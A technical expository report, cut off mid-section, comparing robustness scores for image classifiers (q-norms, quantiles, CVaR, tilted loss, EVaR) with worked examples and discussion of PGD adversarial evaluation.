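# Scoring classifiers by q-norms, quantiles and CVaR of the perturbation loss

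## The losses of a classifier around one input

A classifier is a function that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its robustness is how well its answers hold up under small changes to the input, whether from sensor noise or from someone trying to fool it. Researchers usually measure robustness either by adding random noise to test inputs and averaging the classifier's loss, a number that is large when the classifier does badly, or by searching for the most damaging small change to each input and recording the loss there. The average and the maximum can differ greatly for the same classifier, and several groups have proposed scores that lie between them: q-norms, which weight high losses more heavily as q grows; high quantiles of the loss; and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the mean loss over the worst fraction of changes. The choice of score matters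 most if defenses rank differently as the score moves from the average toward the maximum.

### From one input to a distribution of losses

Much of the work on these scores uses neural networks that classify small images. CIFAR-10, a standard test bed, consists of color photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes (cats, trucks, airplanes and so on), so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. For each class k the network computes a real number z_k, the logit, and it predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If y is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

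−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j).

This loss is zero when the correct class has all the probability, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward zero. With ten classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct class then has more than half the probability. A loss above log 10 (about 2.30) guarantees a wrong one, because some other class must then have more than a tenth. The cruder zero-one loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, so its average over a test set is the error rate. Training and attack algorithms mostly use cross-entropy because it has useful gradients.

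A perturbation δ is a list of 3,072 numbers to add to the image, and a perturbation set Δ contains the perturbations that a test allows. The most common setting for CIFAR images, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), lets each coordinate change by at most 8/255. That is eight levels up or down on the usual 0 to 255 scale for color values, often too little for a person to notice. Δ is then a box in 3,072 dimensions with the image at its center, called an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255.

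The scores between the average and the maximum also need a perturbation distribution μ, which assigns probabilities to the perturbations in Δ. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses the uniform distribution over the box, which draws each coordinate independently and evenly between −8/255 and 8/255. *Robustness between the worst and average case* (Rice, Bair and colleagues, 2021) also uses random flips, small rotations, rescalings and crops. The distribution can also vary with the input. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) gives the example of image noise that increases in darker regions.

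For a fixed classifier h, image x and label y, the loss L(δ) = ℓ(h(x + δ), y) is a function of the perturbation δ on the box. When δ is drawn at random from μ, L(δ) is a random variable, and its distribution is the loss distribution of that input. Under the zero-one loss, L(δ) is 1 with probability p, the share of perturbations that cause an error, and 0 otherwise. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call 1 − p the probabilistic robustness of the input. Under cross-entropy, the distribution can have many shapes, and a long upper tail makes the scores differ.

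A test score takes two steps. It reduces the loss distribution of each input to a single number, and then it averages those numbers over the inputs:

score(h) = E_(x,y) [ S(L(δ), δ ∼ μ) ],

where E_(x,y) is the average over inputs and their labels and S is the chosen summary. The order of the steps matters for almost any summary other than the mean. Take a test set of two images. Classifier A errs on 10% of the perturbations of each image, while classifier B errs on 20% of the perturbations of one image and on none of the other's. The mean zero-one loss is 0.1 for both classifiers. The worst-case zero-one loss is 1 for A, since both images have some perturbation that causes an error, and 0.5 for B.

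### The mean and the maximum

Taking the mean as the summary gives the loss under random perturbation,

E_(x,y) [ E_δ∼μ L(δ) ].

Rice and colleagues point out that this expression underlies common forms of data augmentation, in which developers train on randomly altered copies of their data. The version relevant here is corruption training, which trains the classifier on perturbations drawn at random from μ. The mean is also easy to measure. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a few hundred or a few thousand random draws often suffice.

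Taking the maximum gives the worst-case, or adversarial, loss,

E_(x,y) [ max_δ∈Δ L(δ) ].

Here only the set Δ matters, not μ. A perturbed input inside Δ that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example. Adversarial training searches for a high-loss perturbation of each training input and trains the classifier on the perturbed input.

The two summaries differ greatly for a network without any defense. Robey and colleagues trained such a network on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 94.38% on clean test images, 91.31% averaged over 100 random perturbations per image drawn from the box, and 1.25% against perturbations from a gradient-based search. Rice and colleagues report a mean cross-entropy loss of 0.453 for a standard network on a box of radius 0.03, and a loss of 18.142 at the perturbations their search found. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 64% and about one in 75 million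 for the correct class.

### Why a search only bounds the maximum from below

The search in both experiments was projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack. It starts at a random point in the box and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest. It then moves every coordinate by a fixed amount α in the direction that the sign of the gradient indicates, and clips any coordinate that has left the box back to the boundary:

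x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign ∇_x ℓ(h(x_t), y) ),

where Π is the clipping. (Despite the name, the method climbs the loss.) For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two color levels each within a box of radius eight.

The loss at the perturbation PGD ends on cannot exceed the maximum over the box, so the PGD loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Experiments give mixed evidence on how tight these bounds are. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. In their own tests, however, increasing PGD from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps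 and 20 starts lowered the accuracy of their adversarially trained network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from 93.2% to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%.

PGD can also fail outright. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some failures to cross-entropy. When a network is so confident that p_y rounds to 1, the computed gradient is exactly zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant changes no prediction, but it made PGD effective again on one published CIFAR-10 model. Croce and Hein then combined four attacks and ran them on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

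*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the term obscurity for the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that a given attack finds. In one example, the accuracy of a defense called PixelDefend fell from 75% under the original evaluation to below 10% under a stronger attack. Any comparison of an intermediate score with "the maximum" has the same problem, because the reported maximum is only the highest loss that some attack has found.

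### The case for a score in between

Rice and colleagues object to both ends of the scale, the maximum and the mean. They argue that the maximum can depend on regions of the box so improbable that they effectively have measure zero. A loss of 10 on one billionth of the box gives the same maximum as a loss of 10 on half of it. The mean has the opposite weakness, since a small region of high loss barely changes it. A classifier with a loss of 10 on 1% of perturbations and 0.05 on the rest has a mean loss of about 0.15, the same as a classifier that has a loss of 0.15 everywhere and never makes a mistake.

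Their other example is Gaussian noise. A normal distribution gives some probability density to perturbations of every size, so the worst perturbation can lie arbitrarily far from the original image, and the maximum loss is not meaningful. The mean loss is still well defined, but random Gaussian draws are rarely good adversarial examples. The problem with the maximum arises only when perturbations are unbounded. On the box of radius 8/255 the maximum is meaningful, even if nobody can compute it.

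Several other groups have criticized worst-case accuracy for being all-or-nothing. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, compare a point where the classifier gets 99% of the neighborhood right with one where it gets 1% right. Worst-case accuracy counts both as failures. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, imagine a defense that removes 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every input. Its worst-case accuracy would be 0%, the same as with no defense.

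Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, also made an early argument from acceptable risk. They consider a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Perfect robustness is almost certainly out of reach, yet the manufacturer still has to decide whether the vehicle is safe to deploy. A failure probability can help with that decision because the manufacturer can compare it with a tolerable level, whereas knowing only that some failure exists does not help.

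Not all of these arguments support an intermediate score. Han and colleagues and Webb and colleagues both estimate a probability of error (or its complement), and the probability of error is the mean of the zero-one loss. Their arguments count against using the maximum but are compatible with using the mean. The reason to move away from the mean is Rice and colleagues' other argument, that an average can hide a bad 1% of the losses.

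### When someone chooses the perturbation

The main objection to all such scores is that a classifier is not safe from an attacker just because its high losses are rare under μ. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) treats adversarial examples as moves in a game between an attacker and a defender, whose rules specify what the attacker knows and which inputs the attacker may submit. If the attacker may submit any point in the box, it does not matter how likely random noise is to produce that point.

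The results for the undefended network of Robey and colleagues support this objection. Random noise lowered its accuracy by about three percentage points, and PGD lowered it by 93. For most images, then, the harmful perturbations are a small share of the box, but a gradient search still finds them. Olivier and Raj similarly observe that in ℓ2 balls, which limit the Euclidean length of a perturbation, the set of adversarial examples is far too small to measure by drawing points at random.

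The number of dimensions is part of the explanation. Shrinking the box by 1% along each of its 3,072 dimensions leaves 0.99^3072 of the original volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. A region can therefore span nearly the whole width of the box in every direction and still have negligible probability under the uniform distribution, so low probability is a poor guide to how hard a region is to reach on purpose.

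Carlini and colleagues argue that the worst case matters even without an attacker. Real environments contain randomness that is hard to predict, and random testing is unlikely to distinguish a system that fails once in a billion trials from one that never fails. A million trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. If a capable adversary tries to make the system fail and cannot, this is strong evidence against failure from any unforeseen source. The argument is strongest where the tester's μ is a poor guess at real conditions, since a perturbation that is rare under μ may then be common in use. Uesato and colleagues add that in some deployments a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable, and a low average loss does not rule one out.

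The maximum over a small box is a simplified measure of security. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind match real threats badly. Someone who writes malware, for example, can change the program as much as they like as long as it still does its damage. They defend the box by arguing that a classifier that fails inside it will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too.

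Much of the disagreement therefore depends on who or what selects δ, and by what means. If a share p of perturbations causes an error, an attacker who can only guess at random succeeds at least once in N guesses with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 100 guesses, that is 63% when p is 1%, and 0.01% when p is one in a million. Shrinking the harmful region protects against this attacker, even if part of the region remains. But Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to assume an attacker with full knowledge of the defense, who can follow the gradients instead of guessing. Reducing p from 1% to one in a million may then not help the defender at all.

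## The q-norm, the quantile and CVaR defined and compared

Cutting an error probability from 1% to one in a million divides the mean zero-one loss by 10,000 but leaves the maximum at 1. How far an intermediate score falls depends on the exponent q for the q-norm, and on the tail fraction ρ for the quantile and CVaR.

One invented pair of classifiers, different from the A and B in the two-image example above, is enough to compare all the scores. Classifier A has a cross-entropy loss of 0.1 on 90% of perturbations, 1 on 9.9% and 10 on the remaining 0.1%. Classifier B has a loss of 0.5 on every perturbation. Assume that each classifier has the same loss distribution on every test input, so averaging over inputs changes nothing. With ten classes, B is always right, because 0.5 is below log 2. A is certainly wrong on the 0.1% with a loss of 10, and it may also be wrong on the 9.9% with a loss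 of 1.

A has a lower mean loss than B (0.199 against 0.5) but a higher maximum loss (10 against 0.5). A score that moves from the mean to the maximum must therefore reverse their ranking somewhere in between.

### The q-norm

For a loss L that is never negative and an exponent q ≥ 1, the q-norm is

‖L‖_q = ( E_δ∼μ [ L(δ)^q ] )^(1/q).

Rice and colleagues proposed averaging this number over test inputs and called the result intermediate-q robustness. The exponent q applies to the losses and is unrelated to the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm that fixes the shape of the perturbation set.

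Raising the losses to a power before averaging gives the large ones more weight, and the root afterwards restores the original units. For A at q = 2, the average of the squared losses is

0.900 × 0.01 + 0.099 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.208,

and its square root is 0.456. The perturbations with a loss of 10 contribute 48% of that sum, although they make up only 0.1% of the probability. At q = 1 they contribute 5%. At q = 10 they contribute practically everything, and the q-norm is 5.01. At q = 100 it is 9.33. B's q-norm is 0.5 throughout, so A and B change places at q ≈ 2.10.

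The q-norm can only rise with q. Take exponents q < r. The function t^(r/q) is convex, so by Jensen's inequality (a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function),

( E[L^q] )^(r/q) ≤ E[L^r].

Taking the r-th root of both sides gives ‖L‖_q ≤ ‖L‖_r, with equality only if the loss is constant except on a set of probability zero. The argument assumes that μ is a probability distribution. The more familiar norm of a list of numbers adds the powers without dividing by the length of the list, and it instead falls as the exponent grows.

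The limit is the essential supremum M, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability zero. Since L ≤ M with probability one, no q-norm is larger than M. For the other direction, pick any m below M. The loss exceeds m with some positive probability π, so E[L^q] ≥ m^q π and therefore

‖L‖_q ≥ m π^(1/q).

As q grows, π^(1/q) tends to 1, so the limit of the q-norm is at least m for every m below M. The same bound indicates how quickly the q-norm approaches M. If the loss is close to its maximum on a region of probability π, a q of log(1/π)/log(1/0.9) is enough to bring the q-norm to about 90% of that maximum. This q is about 66 for a probability of 0.001 and 197 for a probability of one in a billion.

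The essential supremum can be smaller than the maximum. If a classifier errs at only one point of the box, its maximum zero-one loss is 1, but its essential supremum and its q-norm for every q are 0, because a single point has probability zero under the uniform distribution. For cross-entropy, the maximum and the essential supremum agree under mild conditions. If the loss is continuous and exceeds m at one point, it exceeds m on a small ball around that point, and the part of that ball inside the box has positive probability. Rice and colleagues therefore state their limit for smooth losses and exclude the zero-one loss. Robey and colleagues add that for a rich enough family of classifiers, the best achievable value can be the same whether training targets the maximum or the essential supremum.

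Under the zero-one loss the q-norm has a simple form. Since 0^q = 0 and 1^q = 1, the average of L^q is just the error probability p, and

‖L‖_q = p^(1/q).

An error probability of 1% gives a q-norm of 0.01 at q = 1, 0.1 at q = 2, 0.63 at q = 10 and 0.95 at q = 100. An error probability of one in a million gives 0.25 at q = 10 and 0.87 at q = 100. Even a very small error region therefore produces a large q-norm at high q, though the q-norm stays below 1 for any finite q unless the error probability is 1.

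On a single input, p^(1/q) increases with p for every q, so the choice of q can change which of two classifiers has the lower zero-one score only over a test set of several inputs. In the earlier two-image example, one classifier had error rates of 10% and 10% and the other had 20% and 0%, which gave the same mean. At q = 2 the first scores 0.316 and the second 0.224, because taking the square root adds more in total to two rates of 10% than to one of 20%.

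### The quantile and quantile accuracy

The quantile score sets aside a share ρ of the perturbations and reports the highest loss among the rest:

Q_ρ(L) = inf { u : P(L > u) ≤ ρ }.

This is the smallest value that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. Robey and colleagues call it the ρ-essential supremum, because it equals the essential supremum when ρ = 0. The usual name in finance is value-at-risk, and statisticians call it the (1 − ρ)-quantile.

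A's loss exceeds 0.1 with probability 0.1 and exceeds 1 with probability 0.001. Its quantile score is therefore 0.1 when ρ is at least 0.1, 1 when ρ is at least 0.001 but below 0.1, and 10 when ρ is below 0.001. B's score is always 0.5, so the order reverses at ρ = 0.1, where A's score jumps between 0.1 and 1. The "≤" in the definition matters at such a jump. Robey and colleagues use it in their formal definition, but an earlier formula in their paper requires P(L ≤ u) to be strictly greater than 1 − ρ. Under that formula, A would score 1 at ρ = 0.1, and no u would satisfy the condition at ρ = 0.

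As ρ rises toward 1, the quantile falls toward the smallest loss, not the mean. Robey and colleagues acknowledge this for general distributions, but they incorrectly claim that ρ = 1/2 recovers the average loss if μ is symmetric, as the uniform and Gaussian distributions are. Symmetry of μ makes the mean and median of the perturbation coincide, but not necessarily those of the loss, which is generally a nonlinear function of the perturbation. For example, if δ is uniform on the interval from −1 to 1 and the loss is δ², the mean loss is 1/3 and the median is 1/4. The claim is true for a loss that is linear in δ, but cross-entropy on a neural network is far from linear. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), includes a revised version of the paper and leaves out the claim.

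For the zero-one loss, the quantile score is 0 if the error probability p is at most ρ and 1 otherwise. Subtracting it from 1 and averaging over the test inputs gives quantile accuracy:

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of test inputs with P_δ∼μ[ h(x + δ) = y ] ≥ 1 − ρ.

An input passes at ρ = 0.01 if the classifier gets at least 99% of its perturbations right. In the two-image example, the classifier with 10% errors on both images has a quantile accuracy of 1 at ρ = 0.15 and 0 at ρ = 0.05. The other classifier, which misclassifies 20% of one image's perturbations, has a quantile accuracy of 0.5 at both settings, so which classifier ranks higher depends on ρ.

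The quantile's main weakness is that it does not depend on how bad the losses above it are. If A's loss on the worst 0.1% of perturbations were 1,000 instead of 10, its quantile at ρ = 0.05 would still be 1. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey of risk measures, illustrates the problem with two triangular distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, the first with values up to 1 and the second with values up to 1/3. Their quantiles at ρ = 0.2 are 0.106 and 0.122, so the distribution with the worse extremes has the better score. Their averages over the worst 20% are 0.404 and 0.230, which reverses the order.

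### CVaR

That average over the worst share is conditional value-at-risk. Its general definition averages the quantile over all tail fractions up to ρ:

CVaR_ρ(L) = (1/ρ) ∫_0^ρ Q_s(L) ds.

CVaR equals the mean at ρ = 1 and rises to the essential supremum as ρ shrinks to 0. Unlike the quantile, it therefore covers the whole range between the two.

If the loss has a continuous distribution, CVaR is simply the mean of the losses at or above the quantile. With a distribution like A's, which puts positive probability on single values, that shortcut fails. The worst 5% of A's perturbations consist of the 0.1% with a loss of 10 and another 4.9% with a loss of 1, so

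CVaR_0.05 = (0.001 × 10 + 0.049 × 1) / 0.05 = 1.18.

The quantile at ρ = 0.05 is 1. The average of all losses of at least 1 is 1.09, but this covers 10% of the perturbations, while the average of all losses above 1 is 10 and covers only 0.1%. To calculate CVaR correctly, we include only enough of the perturbations with a loss of 1 to fill the worst 5%. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* covers such discrete cases and notes that they arise constantly in practice, since any finite sample produces one. For the worst 1%, A's CVaR is (0.010 + 0.009)/0.01 = 1.9.

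For ρ of at least 0.1, A's CVaR is 0.1 + 0.099/ρ, which equals B's 0.5 at ρ = 0.2475. The quantile reversed the order at ρ = 0.1, so the two scores rank A and B differently for any tail fraction ρ between those values. At ρ = 0.2, for example, A's quantile is 0.1 and its CVaR is 0.595, so A is better than B by the quantile and worse by CVaR.

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced a way to compute CVaR without finding the quantile first. In the notation used here, it is

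CVaR_ρ(L) = min_a { a + E[ max(L − a, 0) ] / ρ }.

To see why it works, raise the threshold a slightly. The first term grows at rate 1. The second shrinks at rate P(L > a)/ρ, because only losses above the threshold contribute to it. While more than a share ρ of the losses lies above a, raising a lowers the total, and once less than ρ lies above, raising a increases it. The minimum is therefore at the quantile, and the formula becomes

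CVaR_ρ(L) = Q_ρ(L) + E[ max(L − Q_ρ(L), 0) ] / ρ.

For A at ρ = 0.05, the threshold a = 1 gives 1 + 0.001 × 9/0.05 = 1.18, as before. A threshold of 0.1 gives 2.08 and a threshold of 2 gives 2.16. At ρ = 0.1, every threshold from 0.1 to 1 gives the same minimum of 1.09, since no losses lie strictly between those values. The minimizing threshold then does not identify the quantile uniquely, but CVaR is still well defined.

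The second term of the last formula cannot be negative, so CVaR is never below the quantile. As Rockafellar and Uryasev point out for investment portfolios, a low CVaR therefore guarantees a low value-at-risk. The reverse is not true. For example, if A had a loss of 1,000 on its worst 0.1%, its quantile at ρ = 0.05 would still be 1, but its CVaR would rise from 1.18 to about 21.

Under the zero-one loss, CVaR is the smaller of 1 and p/ρ. It rises linearly with p and reaches 1 at p = ρ, where the quantile score jumps from 0 to 1. At ρ = 1%, an input with p = 0.5% therefore passes under quantile accuracy but has a CVaR of 0.5.

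Papers differ in how they index CVaR. Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, label it by the worst fraction, as this report does. Much of the literature, including Robey and colleagues, labels it by the confidence level 1 − ρ, so their CVaR_0.95 is the mean over the worst 5%. Robey and colleagues also make an error when converting between the two conventions. They identify the ρ-essential supremum with F⁻¹(ρ), where F(u) = P(L ≤ u) is the cumulative distribution function of the loss, but by their own definition it is F⁻¹(1 − ρ). For A at ρ = 0.05, F⁻¹(ρ) is 0.1 and F⁻¹(1 − ρ) is 1. The thesis repeats the error. The error doesn't affect Robey and colleagues' training method, because they correctly pair the ρ-essential supremum with CVaR at confidence level 1 − ρ. They also assert that these two quantities are equal at ρ = 1, but under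 their definition the ρ-essential supremum is then the smallest loss, while CVaR is the mean.

CVaR has a second reading that does not mention tails at all. Mhammedi and colleagues use its dual form,

CVaR_ρ(L) = max { E[ w L ] : w ≥ 0, E[w] = 1, w ≤ 1/ρ },

where w is a set of weights that changes the probabilities of the perturbations. The weights may make any perturbation up to 1/ρ times as likely as it is under μ, but no more. The maximum puts the weight 1/ρ on the worst fraction ρ and zero on everything else, which gives the tail mean again. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* draws the consequence that someone who fears bad outcomes and someone who only distrusts the assumed probabilities can arrive at the same number.

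CVaR partly protects against the risk that a tester's μ is a poor guess at real conditions. If the true distribution of perturbations never has more than 100 times the density of μ, the mean loss in use cannot exceed the CVaR at ρ = 0.01. This guarantee does not cover an attacker who always submits the single worst perturbation, because that attacker's distribution has no such limit on its density.

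### Inequalities between the scores

CVaR also links the quantile to the q-norm. Take the mean over the worst fraction ρ. By Jensen's inequality, its q-th power is at most the mean of L^q over the same fraction. That mean is at most E[L^q]/ρ, because L^q is nowhere negative and the rest of the perturbations can only add to the total. Taking the q-th root gives

Q_ρ(L) ≤ CVaR_ρ(L) ≤ ρ^(−1/q) ‖L‖_q.

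The second inequality is a case of Hölder's inequality, which one can also apply directly to the dual form. Pichler and Schlotter prove it in *Entropy Based Risk Measures* (2018) as part of a more general result and show that the constant ρ^(−1/q) cannot be smaller. The two sides are equal for a zero-one loss with error probability exactly ρ, which has a CVaR of 1 and a q-norm of ρ^(1/q).

For classifier A, the bounds from four values of q compare with the true values as follows.

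| Tail fraction ρ | Quantile | CVaR | Bound, q = 1 | Bound, q = 2 | Bound, q = 10 | Bound, q = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 1.18 | 3.98 | 2.04 | 6.76 | 9.62 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1.90 | 19.9 | 4.56 | 7.94 | 9.77 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 10 | 199 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The bound is poor for small tails when q is low, because the factor ρ^(−1/q) is then large, and for wide tails when q is high, because the q-norm is then close to the maximum. At ρ = 0.05 the best q is about 1.8, which still gives a bound of 2.01 when the true CVaR is 1.18. At ρ = 0.001 the bound is nearly exact for q = 10 and above, because the worst 0.1% of perturbations account for almost all of the average of L^q.

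Part of the slack comes from measuring losses from zero. Pichler and Schlotter study a family of scores that, in the present notation, subtract a threshold first:

min_a { a + ρ^(−1/q) ‖ max(L − a, 0) ‖_q }.

At q = 1 this is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, and a threshold of zero gives the bound above. For A at ρ = 0.05 and q = 2, the best threshold lowers the bound only from 2.04 to 1.99. Most of the gap comes from the squared loss of 10, and a modest threshold does not remove it.

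### Tilted losses and entropic value-at-risk

Exponentials can do the same work as powers. The tilted loss with tilt t > 0 is

T_t(L) = (1/t) log E[ exp(tL) ].

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) develops the tilted loss for averages over training examples, and Robey and colleagues discuss the version that averages over perturbations of one input. The tilted loss tends to the mean as t goes to 0 and to the essential supremum as t grows, and *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) cites a proof that it increases with t. In finance it is called entropic risk. A's tilted loss is 0.46 at t = 0.5, 3.15 at t = 1 and 9.31 at t = 10, and it rises above B's loss of 0.5 at t ≈ 0.52.

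As it approaches the maximum, the tilted loss differs from it by an additive term, whereas the q-norm differs by a multiplicative factor. *Quantum Tilted Loss in Variational Optimization* (2026) gives the standard bounds on the logarithm of a sum of n exponentials, which lies between the largest exponent and that exponent plus log n. It follows that, for n equally likely losses, the tilted loss is at most (log n)/t below the maximum. For A, the tilted loss is close to 10 − 6.91/t when t is large, and the q-norm is close to 10 × 0.001^(1/q) when q is large.

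The two scores also respond differently to a change in the losses themselves. If every loss doubles, the q-norm doubles, and the order of A and B at a given q stays the same. The tilted loss obeys

T_t(cL) = c · T_ct(L),

so doubling the losses has the side effect of doubling the tilt. Even the choice of logarithm then matters. At t = 0.4, with cross-entropy in natural logarithms, A scores 0.33 and B scores 0.50. With base-2 logarithms, which multiply every loss by 1.44, A scores 0.93 and B scores 0.72. Nothing about the classifiers has changed, yet their order has. Anyone who reports a tilted loss has to report the units along with t.

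Adding 1 to every loss raises the tilted loss, the quantile and CVaR by exactly 1, but it raises the q-norm by at most 1 and usually by less, because a constant makes the losses more alike in relative terms. The exponent at which A and B swap ranks moves from 2.10 to about 3.0, so at q = 2.5 the added constant changes the better one from B to A. This matters less in practice for cross-entropy, which has a natural zero, but a training loss with an extra penalty term may not have one.

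Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) removes the tilted loss's dependence on units by choosing the tilt afresh for each loss distribution. It starts from Chernoff's bound,

P(L ≥ u) ≤ exp(−tu) · E[ exp(tL) ].

Setting the right-hand side equal to ρ and solving for u gives T_t(L) + log(1/ρ)/t, a value that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) goes through this derivation for rewards, where the signs are reversed. EVaR is the smallest such value over all tilts:

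EVaR_ρ(L) = inf_(t>0) { T_t(L) + log(1/ρ)/t }.

According to *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), EVaR lies above CVaR, which lies above the quantile, and EVaR tends to the essential supremum as ρ goes to 0. In Pichler and Schlotter's dual form, EVaR is the highest mean loss over all distributions whose relative entropy from μ (a measure of how far one distribution departs from another) is at most log(1/ρ). CVaR is the highest mean loss over distributions with density at most 1/ρ times that of μ. These all meet the entropy condition, so EVaR is a maximum over a larger set and lies above CVaR.

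How much EVaR exceeds CVaR depends on the shape of the tail. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2017) compares the three scores for a normal distribution. At ρ = 0.05 the quantile lies 1.64 standard deviations above the mean, CVaR 2.06 and EVaR 2.45. For A, whose tail is far heavier, CVaR is 1.18 and EVaR is 5.44 at the same ρ. EVaR's exponential weighting counts A's rare loss of 10 so heavily that B ranks ahead of A for nearly every tail fraction.

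| Score | All losses multiplied by c > 0 | Constant c > 0 added to all losses | A scores lower than B for |
|---|---|---|---|
| q-norm | score multiplied by c | score rises by at most c | q below 2.10 |
| Quantile | score multiplied by c | score rises by c | ρ of at least 0.1 |
| CVaR | score multiplied by c | score rises by c | ρ above 0.2475 |
| Tilted loss | c times the score at tilt ct | score rises by c | t below about 0.52 |
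| EVaR | score multiplied by c | score rises by c | ρ above about 0.93 |

In finance, a score is called coherent if it passes both tests in the table, never falls when losses rise, and never scores the sum of two losses higher than the sum of their separate scores. CVaR and EVaR are coherent. The q-norm fails the test for added constants, and the tilted loss fails the test for scaling, a difference that *RASR* (2022) also records in its comparison of risk measures. The quantile fails the condition on sums. Suppose two classifiers each have a loss of 1 on 4% of the perturbations and 0 elsewhere, and the two sets of perturbations don't overlap. At ρ = 0.05 both quantiles are 0, but the sum of the two losses is 1 on 8% of the perturbations, so its quantile is 1.

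### Whether q has an interpretation

Robey and colleagues object that q in the q-norm and t in the tilted loss have no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting classifier. They argue that this makes q and t hard to choose and interpret, whereas ρ has a plain meaning, the share of perturbations on which the classifier may do badly. The thesis makes the same objection.

The parameter ρ has a plain meaning. A quantile accuracy of 80% at ρ = 0.01 means that for 80% of test images, the classifier is correct on at least 99% of the perturbations. A q-norm of 0.3 at q = 10 has no similarly plain interpretation. The meaning of ρ does depend on μ, since 1% of a uniform distribution over a box is very different from 1% of a distribution over small rotations. The q-norm also depends on μ.

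But the claim that q has no clear relationship to robustness is too strong. The inequality in the previous part turns any q-norm into a limit on the tail. If ‖L‖_q = c, then for every ρ at once, the loss exceeds c ρ^(−1/q) on at most a share ρ of the perturbations. Equivalently,

P(L ≥ u) ≤ (c/u)^q for every u > 0.

So q determines how fast the bound on the tail shrinks. When the threshold u doubles, the bound on the share of perturbations with loss above u falls by a factor of 2^q. A quantile score, by contrast, fixes one point of the loss distribution and does not limit how large the losses beyond it can be.

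Setting u = log 2 bounds the error probability, since every error has a cross-entropy loss of at least that much. A q-norm of 0.1 at q = 1 allows errors on up to 14% of the perturbations. The same 0.1 at q = 2 allows 2.1%, and at q = 10 it allows about four in a billion. There is even a bound for a whole test set. An input can fail at tolerance ρ only if its q-norm exceeds ρ^(1/q) log 2, and the share of inputs with so large a q-norm cannot exceed the average q-norm divided by that number. Hence

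1 − ProbAcc(ρ) ≤ (average q-norm) / (ρ^(1/q) log 2).

If the average q-norm is 0.1 at q = 10, at most 23% of inputs can fail at ρ = 0.01. The same average at q = 1 gives an uninformative bound of more than 100%.

These guarantees help only when the q-norm is small. A's q-norm at q = 10 is 5.01, far above log 2, so the bound on its error probability is useless, although A errs on at most 10% of perturbations. A large q-norm also does not show whether the loss is moderate over a wide region or extreme over a tiny one. The objection therefore still holds in a weaker form, because q means little without the value of the norm, and even together they only bound the tail, whereas ρ and the quantile give an exact statement about one part of it.

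No fixed rule for converting q into ρ works for all loss distributions. *Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2015) compares the two kinds of score on a list of five numbers, using the rule q = 1/ρ². At ρ = 0.5 the rule gives q = 4, and the scores of the absolute values are fairly close, at 10.2 for CVaR and 9.0 for the q-norm. For A at ρ = 0.05, the rule gives q = 400, and the scores are 1.18 for CVaR and 9.83 for the q-norm. With the zero-one loss, the ρ that matches a given q depends on the error probability p. For q > 1 and p between 0 and 1, CVaR and the q-norm are equal only when ρ = p^(1 − 1/q). At q = 2, the matching tail fraction is 10% for an input with p = 1%, and 0.1% for an input with p equal to one in a million.

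## Choosing the perturbation distribution, q and the tail fraction

Both q and ρ determine how small a region of high loss can be and still affect the score. By the lower bound derived earlier, if a region has probability v under μ and a loss of at least M, the q-norm is at least M·v^(1/q). Since v^(1/q) = exp(−log(1/v)/q), q has to be comparable to log(1/v) for the region to affect the score noticeably. At q = log(1/v) the region contributes 37% of M, and at much smaller q it contributes almost nothing. The required q is about 21 for a region of probability 10^−9 and about 115 for one of probability 10^−50.

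If v is at most ρ, the loss in the region does not affect the quantile, and CVaR gives the region the weight v/ρ. The table lists each score as a share of M when the loss outside the region is zero.

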